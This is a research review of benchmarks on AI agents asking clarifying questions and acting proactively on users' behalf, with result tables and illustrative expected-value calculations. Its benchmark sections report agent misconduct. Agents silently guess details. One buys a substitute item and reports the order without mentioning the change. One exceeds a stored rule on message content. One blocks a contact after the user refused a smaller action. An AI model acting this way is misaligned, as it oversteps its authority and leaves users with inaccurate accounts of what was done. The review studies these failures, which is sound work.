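This calculation assumes that the need stays the same and that the agent would otherwise repeat its mistake. If the user notices and corrects the first wrong booking, the mistake happens only once, and the question is again worth 0.75 (ignoring the effort of correcting it). Reusing the answer therefore adds the most value where users do not notice errors, such as fares that are always slightly too high. It adds none for the traveller with the cello, whose need applies to only one journey.

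Earlier methods for teaching models to ask questions focused only on the current conversation or task. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), GATE prompts a model to find out what a user wants through open-ended questions, and STaR-GATE fine-tunes a model to ask useful ones. CollabLLM trains a model on how its replies affect the rest of a simulated conversation.

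Wang and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, counts a question's benefit to later tasks. In their example, asking about seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, however often the user flies. Over four bookings, the total benefit is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty for asking.

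The agent goes through a list of preferences and picks out the ones it does not know. For each, it estimates how often the user will need different kinds of task, and works through sample tasks to see how much knowing the preference would improve its choices. It then subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. It asks the questions that offer the most benefit for that effort and risk, up to a limit for each interaction, and saves the rest for later.

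Wang and colleagues tested the method on 16 types of task, from booking flights to buying gifts, using simulated users with 27 attributes each. The table gives averages for 180 users over ten tasks.

| How the agent chose its questions | Questions asked | Benefit from tasks | Net benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asked everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Asked what a language model considered most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
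| Counted only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Counted later tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Knew the user's answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Counting an answer's benefit to later tasks gave only a small advantage over counting its benefit to the current task alone, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was clearer over 20 tasks, where 34.4 per cent of the preferences worth asking about within the budget were worth it only because the answer could be reused. The agent that considered one task at a time learned 5.1 per cent of these preferences, while the new method learned 80.3 per cent. Among the 120 users who had such preferences, the new method's net benefit was 13.73, against 13.46 for the one-task agent, a small but significant difference.

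The new method also asked too many questions. The planner that had all the information in advance learned only 44.9 per cent of the preferences that depended on reuse, yet achieved a higher net benefit than the new method. It never needed to ask about one before the first task that used the answer. An agent can therefore wait until the user books a flight to ask about seats, as long as it considers future flights when deciding whether to ask.

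Letting a language model ask about whatever seemed important was worse than asking nothing. It asked about every irrelevant detail in the test, such as a favourite colour. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a stronger one might choose better. They also found no measurable gain from predicting each user's future tasks rather than assuming that all types of task were equally likely. No real person answered the questions, and the researchers set the penalty for asking each one.

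The simulated users' preferences stayed the same, but real preferences change. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. In a later conversation she talks about trying local bakeries, and by the third she has developed a taste for sweet things. The researchers showed people 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between possible replies.

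When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, 90.4 per cent of choices favoured acting on it directly. When it was unclear whether the preference still held, only 8.5 per cent did, while 82 per cent favoured a reply that asked for more information, checked the old preference or offered alternatives. The language models in the study usually kept acting on the stored preference even then. People's tolerance for questions therefore seems to depend on whether there is a reason to ask. When an agent weighs whether to ask a question whose answer it will reuse, it should count only the tasks it expects before the preference changes, and it should ask again when something suggests that the preference has changed.

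## How well current agents infer and ask

To judge whether a question is worth asking, an agent must notice that a detail is missing and work out whether the user's history can supply it. Until recently, few tests covered both steps. Some provided a history but nobody to ask, while others provided a simulated user but no history, which forced the agent to ask about every gap. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) provides both but does not label which details the history could settle, so its scores can't be used to tell whether a question was necessary.

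*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added those labels. The researchers, from Ohio State University and Apple, built a simulated iPhone with 26 invented apps for tasks such as booking restaurants, ordering groceries and sending money. The phone belongs to one fictional person, Jordan Avery, and comes with a log of 3,051 past events. An agent reads the log, receives one of 130 incomplete requests and operates the phone by tapping, typing and swiping. It can also send Jordan a question. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, with a list of the missing facts and instructions to reveal each one only if the agent asks for it.

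Every missing detail is either inferable or ask-only. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from Jordan's past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of people. Of the 130 tasks, 76 contain at least one ask-only detail.

### How one dinner booking scores

In another task, Jordan wants a table for dinner tomorrow and is "in the mood for Japanese this time, somewhere nice". Jordan wants it at 7.30 for three people but doesn't say so. In the log, Jordan chooses a type of seat for every booking, and typically sits at the bar in an izakaya (a Japanese pub).

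One agent chose an izakaya over a ramen shop because it was nicer. The agent left the party size at the app's preset two, took the first free slot, at 7.00, and left the seating at "No Preference". On the review page it noted that everything matched the request, then confirmed the booking.

Ning and colleagues score each task against a list of criteria, about five on average, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not. Action criteria cover the operations that the request calls for, and personalisation criteria cover the details that depend on the user. Here the agent completed the action by making a reservation, but it missed the seating, which it could have inferred, and the party size and time, which it had to ask about. It booked a table for two at 7.00 instead of three at 7.30. A task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion, so this one failed.

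Two more measures cover the questions themselves:

*recall* = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all ask-only details

*precision* = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all requests for information

A message that asks for two things counts as two requests, and a repeated request counts again. In the dinner task, the agent asked about neither of the two ask-only details, so its recall was zero. If it had asked how many people were coming, what time they wanted and whether Jordan liked sitting at the bar, its recall would have been two out of two. Its precision would have been two out of three, because the answer to the last question was already in the log. The published figures are calculated by adding up the counts from all the tasks and then dividing.

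### What seven agents got right

| Agent | Whole tasks | Required actions | Inferable criteria | Ask-only criteria | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
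| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, completed 91.6 per cent of the required actions but only 47.7 per cent of whole tasks. Some of that gap arises because a task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of five criteria, independently, would complete only 59 per cent of tasks. But Opus 5 was also much weaker on personal details than on actions. It met 76.3 per cent of the criteria that depended on details it could infer and 51.3 per cent of those that depended on details it could learn only by asking. It asked about 44.2 per cent of the details in the second group.

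Some agents also got details right without asking. Kimi K3 met 39.3 per cent of the ask-only criteria but asked about only 15.9 per cent of the details. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A user who saw only the finished bookings could not tell which details the agent had guessed.

These scores are a little out of date, since Opus 5.5 has replaced Opus 5 and Google has released Gemini 4. The comparison also included no OpenAI model.

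### Silent guesses and unnoticed decisions

Ning and colleagues manually reviewed every task that two agents failed, 79 for Sonnet 5 and 96 for Qwen3.8-27B. Sonnet 5 made at least one mistake about Jordan's needs in 89 per cent of its failures, and Qwen did in 84 per cent, so difficulty operating the phone was seldom the only problem.

In a "silent guess", the agent recognises that a detail is unspecified but fills it in without asking. Jordan once requested a ride "with friends". The agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car one seat too small. Qwen's written reasoning often included the option of asking but ended with a justification for guessing.

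In a "silent default", the agent never notices there is a decision to make. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", accepted the dates the app had already filled in. The party of two in the dinner booking was also a default that the agent accepted.

Agents made similar mistakes with details in the log. The dinner agent never considered seating. Another agent, asked to record Jordan's "usual morning workout", found a long series of morning jogs and started recording a run, although Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier.

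A better rule for when to ask could prevent silent guesses, because the agent has already identified a choice. It would not prevent silent defaults, because the agent first needs a way to find the choices an app has made for the user.

Agents asked more readily when something visibly went wrong. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual and did better on details they could learn only by asking. Even so, one agent that could not find Jordan's cream-coloured tumbler bought a pink one, when Jordan would have accepted black, and reported the order without mentioning the colour.

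### Making agents ask before they start

The researchers then added a clarification phase for two of the agents. Before using the phone, each agent read the request and the log, listed the details it could not work out, and asked Jordan about each one.

| | Whole tasks | Ask-only criteria | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
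| Sonnet 5, with clarification phase | 53.8% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 26.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with clarification phase | 35.4% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

With this extra step, Sonnet 5 completed more tasks than Opus 5 did without it, but more than half of Sonnet 5's requests were unnecessary. The published rates imply about one unnecessary request per task, compared with one in every seven tasks without the step. For each additional task that Sonnet 5 got entirely right, Jordan had to answer nine or ten more requests, about six of them unnecessary. By the rule for when a question is worth asking, that many extra requests are justified for flights but not for groceries.

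Sonnet 5 asked extra questions even though the instructions for the phase told it not to pad its list. It often could not tell that the log already contained the answer or that the detail did not matter.

### Does knowing more about the user help?

A longer memory helps an agent mainly with details it can infer. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from Jordan's log instead of none, its score on inferable criteria rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Adding the rest of the log didn't raise it further. The score on ask-only criteria hardly changed. As the history grew, Qwen asked fewer needless questions but also missed more of the necessary ones, and its recall fell from 33.6 to 21.2 per cent.

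*The Severance Problem* (2026) found a similar effect when models give advice. Litvak and Liu wrote 30 requests for advice on matters such as health, money and careers, and paired them with ten invented people. For each request, they listed the personal facts that a good answer should use or ask about. Without any information about the person, five models mentioned on average between 1.75 and 2.55 relevant missing facts per answer. With a short summary of the person in memory, every model mentioned fewer, between 1.09 and 2.18. The share of answers containing fabricated information rose from at most 1 per cent to between 3.7 and 11.7 per cent.

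Memory still made the answers more useful on average, so Litvak and Liu keep it and add a list of the kinds of information the model may lack, such as the person's health, deadlines, dependants, history and feelings, with each entry filled in or marked unknown. Adding the list roughly doubled the number of unknowns mentioned in the models' answers and reduced the rate of fabrication to between 1.7 and 4.0 per cent.

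The comparison somewhat overstates the list's benefit, because the list's categories overlap with the facts the judge was looking for. The profiles were also synthetic, the models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and giving advice differs from running errands. But the idea transfers easily. A booking agent could keep a standing list that includes who else is coming and whether anyone has trouble with stairs, and could then notice when one of those entries is blank.

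### Hidden needs across many sessions

Each of Jordan's tasks starts afresh, but a personal agent works for the same person for months. *π-BENCH* (May 2026) tests this longer relationship. It has five simulated users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier), each with 20 sessions of work that share files and conventions. For example, the agent might learn in one session how the user likes files named, then need to remember this in a later one without being told again.

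Each request has "hidden intents", the benchmark's term for unstated requirements. The agent can satisfy one without being told or uncover it by asking a question. If it does neither, the simulated user states the requirement so that the work can continue. The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents the agent handled in either of the first two ways. A separate completeness score measures the finished work against a checklist.

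Nine models scored between 43.1 and 67.0 per cent on proactivity and between 52.1 and 67.6 per cent on completeness. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest completeness. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6 per cent on completeness but only 43.1 per cent on proactivity, so its work was respectable largely because the user kept filling in what it had missed. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine, including the two top scorers.

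The models satisfied 44 to 63 per cent of hidden intents unaided and drew out only 8 to 12 per cent by asking. Users had to volunteer the other 26 to 47 per cent. When a model did not satisfy an intent unaided, it asked about that intent at most 28 per cent of the time. This rate is not quite the same as recall in *iPrefBench*, since earlier sessions or files could have revealed some of these intents. The simulated user also speaks up as soon as the model misses something, which may pre-empt a question the model would have asked later.

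Removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points across three models, but completeness by only 2.5. Those sessions therefore mostly saved the user from explaining things again.

### Adapting to how a person likes to be asked

People also differ in how they want to work with an agent. Some want to confirm every step, while others want to give all the information at the start and hear nothing until the job is done. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defined 31 such preference settings, covering 14 aspects of an interaction, and gave one to each simulated user, who showed the preference through behaviour but never stated it.

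The researchers tested four models on 283 samples, with and without a past conversation from which the models could infer the user's preference. With the conversation, the average score for matching the preference rose 18.5 per cent, from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, and a broader set of user experience scores rose 7.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash's preference score rose 32.2 per cent, while Kimi K2's rose only 4.1 per cent. The other two models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. All four have since been superseded.

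The result suggests that an agent can learn from experience how much to ask a particular person, though this is probably harder than the result implies. Each simulated user had a single, consistent preference, while a real person may want to confirm payments but not restaurant times, and may change their mind when in a hurry. The models that received the conversation were also told to look for preferences in it, so the instruction may account for some of the gain. The same four models judged the interactions. The only check against human judgment was five volunteers' ratings of 20 conversations, which agreed moderately to well with the models' ratings (correlations of 0.52 to 0.78).

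### How simulated users bias the results

All these benchmarks use simulated users, and their flaws do not all push the scores in the same direction.

Jordan's log probably makes inferring preferences look easier than it is in practice. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, reviewers edited the log until the evidence was clear. A real history includes presents for other people, meals that a colleague chose and purchases the user regretted. The main test also gave the agent the whole log, while an agent in use would often have to search for the relevant part.

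The results are less certain, and perhaps too favourable, because they come from only one persona. Jordan, the persona, cycles by the Golden Gate and eats at izakayas, and a model can probably use general knowledge to guess more accurately about such a person than about someone with less typical habits. Park and colleagues' model of questioning suggests that people with less typical habits are the ones an agent most needs to ask.

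Jordan, the simulated user, makes the clarification phase in particular look more effective than it would be with real people. When Ning and colleagues checked 89 exchanges with Jordan, 86 of the replies were accurate and answered exactly what the agent had asked. A real person may ignore a question, misread it or have no preference yet. The rise in Sonnet 5's success rate from 39.2 to 53.8 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

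Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human behaviour, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, showed little real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

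Even this study probably understates the difference for personal errands. Its human participants were playing a role from written instructions, so they too knew what they were supposed to want and didn't have to discover their preferences along the way.

The bias also varies with the task and the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, and they were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

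Other features of *iPrefBench* make agents look worse than they would in practice. Jordan never volunteers anything, whereas a real person might say up front that three people are coming. Only one answer counts as correct, although many diners who had 7.30 in mind would be content with 7.00. Wherever possible, the designers chose answers that differed from the app's presets, to stop agents from succeeding by luck. Presets are often right in ordinary life, so keeping one without asking does less harm than it does in the test. The precision figures may also be too harsh on agents that ask about details they could have inferred, because a user might be glad to confirm such a detail before paying a deposit.

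Using one model in several roles creates a subtler problem. Claude Sonnet 5 played Jordan, judged the results and was one of the agents tested. In *π-BENCH*, GPT-5.4 had the same three roles and came first on proactivity. In both cases, audits by people and by other models agreed closely with the judging, so serious favouritism in the scoring is unlikely. The audits are weaker evidence that the simulated users treated all agents equally during the conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that four existing sets of checks all failed to detect a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

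Recall in *iPrefBench* is probably the figure least affected by these problems, because whether an agent asks how many people are coming depends mostly on what it does before Jordan replies. The finding that agents ask too little is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many tasks they would get right for a real person.

### Missing ability or a habit of not asking?

An agent might fail to ask because it cannot see what is missing, or because it learned in training to continue without asking. Most of the evidence on asking too little suggests the second cause. The standard instructions in *iPrefBench* already told agents to ask rather than guess when a detail mattered and they could not settle it. When agents did ask, their questions were almost always clear and answerable. Sonnet 5's recall more than tripled, without any new training, when it had to consider questions as a separate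 step.

In an earlier benchmark, models could not choose whether to ask. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) had models play Twenty Questions, answer personal queries and summarise texts for a simulated user with hidden preferences. The model had to ask one question per turn, up to 20 in the game and ten in the other tasks. It then produced an answer, and a judge checked whether the answer met every preference.

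The four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) were small and have long been superseded, but they still succeeded between 32 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three hidden preferences, they succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on medical care but only 20 to 50 per cent on shopping. Weak models could draw out many of a user's preferences when they had to ask, though their questions did not always address the relevant subject. When a simulated user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about diet in its third question. Qwen asked about regional dishes and festivals first, and reached diet in its fifth.

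Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested a more active user, who could comment on a draft instead of waiting for the right question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate at summarising patents then rose from 64 to 100 per cent, so the model had evidently found it harder to learn the user's preferences than to act on them.

Small changes to a request can also determine whether a model asks a question, which suggests that asking depends more on habit than on ability. Sturgeon and colleagues found an average score of 24.2 per cent on the part of HumanAgencyBench that tests clarifying questions, with 12 older models scoring below 10 per cent. The newest models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, reached 66.9 per cent, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

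Training is a plausible cause. Ning and colleagues attribute the errors they found to agents being "optimized for autonomous execution". *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that the examples used to teach agents to ask questions usually reward fluent wording rather than how much a question reduces uncertainty. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which ten models all asked too little, increasingly so as conversations went on, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools.

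Habit is only part of the explanation. With the clarification phase, Sonnet 5 still missed 15 per cent of the ask-only details and Qwen3.8-27B missed 31 per cent, although finding them was now their only task. Habit is an even less likely explanation for the fall in precision, because an agent that only needed permission to ask would have asked mostly useful questions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent can recognise uncertainty and still take the wrong next step, for example by asking when every possible answer would lead to the same action. Agents therefore seem to lack some of the ability needed to choose the right questions, although their reluctance to ask looks mostly like habit.

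Developers can train agents in when and how to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for asking at the right time with another for questions that recover the missing fact. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) rewards a model for adapting to each simulated user, including some who will answer only at the start, some who want multiple-choice questions and some who want no questions at all. But asking more questions may have a drawback besides the interruption, since *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people spent less time checking an assistant's answers after it had asked them clarifying questions.

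## When an agent should act without being asked

An agent that waits for requests can ask how many guests to book for, but only after the user has noticed that a friend's birthday is coming up, decided on dinner and remembered to ask for a table. If people have to do this for every errand, the agent takes over the booking and some of the choosing, but users still do the planning.

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, point out that people sometimes don't know that something needs doing, and that describing a need to an assistant takes effort. In their example, a user has a half-finished shopping list when a roommate messages to say they are out of soap. A proactive agent adds soap to the list. A reactive agent waits for the user to ask, and in the time it takes to ask, the user could have added soap themselves.

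Full delegation requires proactivity, which means that the agent anticipates a need and starts helping without an explicit request. Jiang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for an agent that seeks out useful information in a conversation the user has begun. Without a request, an agent can be wrong about whether the user wants help as well as how to help. An agent is over-proactive when it acts too early or goes further than the evidence or its authority supports.

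### Doing nothing, offering or acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how software could decide whether to act without being asked. His test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped add meetings to the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, offering help and acting.

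Suppose an agent reads a message from the user's friend suggesting dinner on Thursday at the usual place. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the agent to book a table. The scores below are illustrative.

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to book | 7 | −2 | 9*p* − 2 |
| Book | 10 | −20 | 30*p* − 20 |

When the user wants a dinner booked, offering to book it scores lower than booking it because the user still has to read and answer the offer. When the user doesn't want it, booking is the worse mistake because it may commit them to a dinner they hoped to avoid, while an offer only wastes a moment.

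Offering is better than doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.22 (9*p* − 2 > 0). Booking is better than offering when *p* is above about 0.86 (30*p* − 20 > 9*p* − 2). An agent that is 10 per cent sure should therefore do nothing, one that is 50 per cent sure should offer, and one that is 95 per cent sure should book.

The second threshold depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. If an unwanted booking costs *L*, booking is better than offering when

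*p* > (*L* − 2) / (*L* + 1)

If the user can cancel free of charge and *L* falls from 20 to 5, the threshold for acting drops from 0.86 to 0.5. If the restaurant keeps a large deposit and *L* rises to 100, the threshold rises to 0.97. The threshold for offering stays at 0.22 in both cases, because an offer commits the user to nothing.

Interruptions are also more disruptive when the user is busy. If the penalty for an unwanted offer is 6 instead of 2, and the other scores in the table stay the same, the agent should keep quiet until *p* reaches about 0.46 and book above about 0.82. A busy user should therefore get fewer offers, and the agent should act alone slightly more often when it is nearly certain.

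### A need does not give permission

Horvitz's calculation assumes that the agent can choose any of the three options. But an agent could be 99 per cent sure that the user would like a table and still have no authority to make promises in the user's name. Adding a penalty for exceeding its authority would not fully solve this, because an agent that was confident enough would still go ahead. It is safer for the agent to consider only the options the user has permitted, and to use the expected values to choose among them.

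*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar entry for a trip. The entry may prompt an agent to check a database for the supplies the traveller needs and a file for authorisation to buy them. If supplies are missing, the agent has good reason to send a reminder, but it needs the authorisation before it buys anything.

An agent should act differently for users who have the same need but have given it different permissions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper who asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should discover that the shopper's laptop also needs a £10 cable, and prepare a plan to buy both. The scenario has three versions, all with the same evidence about what the shopper needs. In the first, the shopper wants to approve the plan before the agent saves it. In the second, the agent may save the plan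 but not place the order. In the third, it may also place the £160 order, but not submit a later claim for a refund.

### How people judged 8,000 responses

Pei and colleagues published their test in October 2026. It has 50 fictional people, five in each of ten areas of life such as travel, health and household management. Each has email, a calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, along with a database and text files. Each person also has eight scenarios, two for each of four types of need:

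- **Dependency:** something required for a future activity is missing.
- **Blockage:** an activity has started and cannot continue.
- **Risk:** something bad may happen but has not happened yet.
- **Opportunity:** the person could gain something optional, and would lose nothing by missing it.

A scenario unfolds over four to six events, such as an incoming email or a changed appointment. The researchers can stop after any event and ask the agent what it would do. The agent may search the records for as long as it likes before taking one action or none. The designers required every scenario to include a point when it is too early to help and a later point when it is too late. They also put at least one fact needed for a good decision in the database or files, so that the agent could not rely on the events alone.

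Pei and colleagues sort an agent's responses into four levels. At the lowest level, observation, the agent only looks. At the attention level, it alerts the user. At the preparation level, it drafts or organises something without making an outside commitment. At the execution level, it sends something, makes a payment or changes the user's plans. A higher level is not necessarily better.

Ten models gave 800 responses each. Twenty annotators decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning useful, grounded in the evidence, well timed and suitably limited. They could also accept silence. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. The table shows six of the models, and each figure is a percentage of that model's responses. A response can be both too early and excessive.

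| Model | Took no action | Wrongly took no action | Too early | Excessive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.13 | 7.38 | 10.50 | 7.00 | 72.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.75 | 6.75 | 10.88 | 8.38 | 69.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.63 | 0.88 | 21.38 | 14.63 | 65.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.88 | 0.13 | 27.63 | 19.25 | 55.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.38 | 0.00 | 25.38 | 19.75 | 55.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.50 | 0.13 | 26.25 | 14.75 | 51.75 |

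Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an unacceptable response more than a quarter of the time. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses across all ten models, and 61.20 per cent of these were premature, excessive or both. Premature interventions were almost three times as common as late ones, and excessive ones were about twice as common as insufficient ones.

GPT-5.6 Luna intervened too early in 26.25 per cent of its responses but prepared or carried out an action in only 10.5 per cent, so most of its premature interventions must have been alerts to the user. An early alert does much less harm than an early payment, but users who get too many alerts may stop reading them.

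Some excessive actions broke a rule that the agent had already read. In one scenario, the family's stored instructions allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 found the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive.

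### Why it can be right to do nothing

Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have helped, yet only 55.13 per cent of its responses were acceptable. It did nothing in only three of its 800 responses, so it could have made at most three errors of inaction. A model that always intervened would make no such errors, even if its help was unwelcome.

The published rates imply that annotators accepted 438 of Qwen's interventions and 401 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. But Qwen also intervened badly 359 times, against 158 for Gemini. Gemini correctly did nothing 182 times, which was about three quarters of the times it decided not to act.

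Two Gemini models compared at the same 623 points show a similar trade-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than 3.8 Flash. This added 5.94 percentage points of acceptable interventions and lost 20.71 percentage points of acceptable silence. But intervening more is not always worse. Qwen3.8-27B intervened much more often than the smaller, older Qwen3.5-9B and scored 14.43 points higher where both were tested, largely because the older model more often did nothing or too little.

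Deciding to do nothing can take as much work as acting. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 16.74 search commands before correctly staying silent and 14.65 before an acceptable intervention. Annotators accepted 59.0 per cent of alerts from agents that had read something in the database or files, compared with 40.8 per cent of other alerts. The gap shrank to about nine points when the researchers compared responses at the same point and allowed for differences between models. Agents chose whether to read, so reading may not explain all of the remaining gap.

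Some responses were rejected even though they came at the right time. Of these, 53 per cent of the alerts gave too little help, and 76 per cent of the executed actions went too far. An alert such as "your trip is tomorrow" adds little if the user already knows, so the agent needs to say what is missing and where to get it.

### How reliable is HALO?

The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the people, records and events in each scenario. Two human reviewers checked each one, with a third settling split votes, and they sent 111 of the 400 back for revision. This should have removed many implausible cases. But every scenario still leads to one real need and includes enough evidence to identify it, whereas in ordinary life many emails and calendar entries lead to nothing. Agents that intervene too readily in the test might therefore do even worse in practice.

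Only one annotator judged each response, so the study cannot show how often annotators would agree. Whether a reminder is helpful or intrusive is partly a matter of taste, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. The same person judged all ten models on a given scenario, which makes the ranking more reliable than the exact scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 17-point lead over 3.1 Pro probably does not depend on who judged the responses, but its three-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 might.

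The 61.20 per cent figure also depends on where the researchers stopped the scenarios. If more of the stopping points had come after the right moment to help, the models would have had more chances to be late. The researchers say that their mix of needs does not show how common each failure is in everyday use. They also reset the scenario before each response, so the results do not show how a series of unnecessary reminders would affect a user.

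### Predicting needs from real behaviour

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of volunteers, mostly students, at their computers instead of invented scenarios. The data cover more than 500 hours and 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The researchers gave models the previous five minutes of activity and asked them to predict whether the person needed help. A person counted as needing help if they turned to an AI assistant at that moment.

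The best model without special training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4 per cent of the time. It identified 81.1 per cent of the moments when people sought help, but only 60.8 per cent of its predictions of a need were correct. GPT-4o-mini identified 96.2 per cent of those moments, largely because it predicted a need almost every time, but only 52.7 per cent of its predictions were correct. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

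Under the illustrative thresholds for the dinner booking, a 61 per cent chance of being right is enough to make an offer but far too low to act. That figure also overstates the model's reliability, because the results imply that people sought help at about half of the moments in the test. If someone needed help at only one moment in 20 and DeepSeek made errors at the same rates, about 8 per cent of its interventions would be welcome, too few to justify even an offer. The real figure would probably be higher than 8 per cent, because the researchers deliberately chose moments without a request that resembled moments with one.

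Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 741 examples of real behaviour, and its accuracy rose from 57.3 to 74.0 per cent. The same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62.1 per cent. People consulted an assistant in bursts, whereas a language model deciding when to consult one spread its requests much more evenly. Agents trained only on simulated users may therefore learn the wrong timing.

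However, people who turn to a chatbot don't necessarily want it to interrupt them, since some would rather ask in their own time. The data also miss needs that people never noticed, which are the ones a proactive agent would be most useful for.

### When the user says no

An agent that offers help must also accept a refusal. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated Android phone. In 64 tasks, the agent receives no request and must decide whether to act, ask or stay silent using only the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour. The same situation recurs for four fictional users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother), because an action that suits one person's routine may be wrong for another.

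In one case, a text message arrived saying "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The developer had no habit of saving such numbers automatically. The agent asked whether it should act, and the simulated user said no. The agent then decided that the message was spam and blocked Bob without asking, which was much more drastic than the minor favour the user had refused.

Chen and colleagues measured how often agents acted when they should, stayed silent when they should and stopped after a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for acting, 70.8 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B scored 73.7 per cent for staying silent but only 31.8 per cent for acting. Qwen3.5-122B had the best score for stopping after a refusal, 83.3 per cent, but was weak at the other two skills. Since a user can refuse only after an agent asks, the scores for stopping probably come from few cases.

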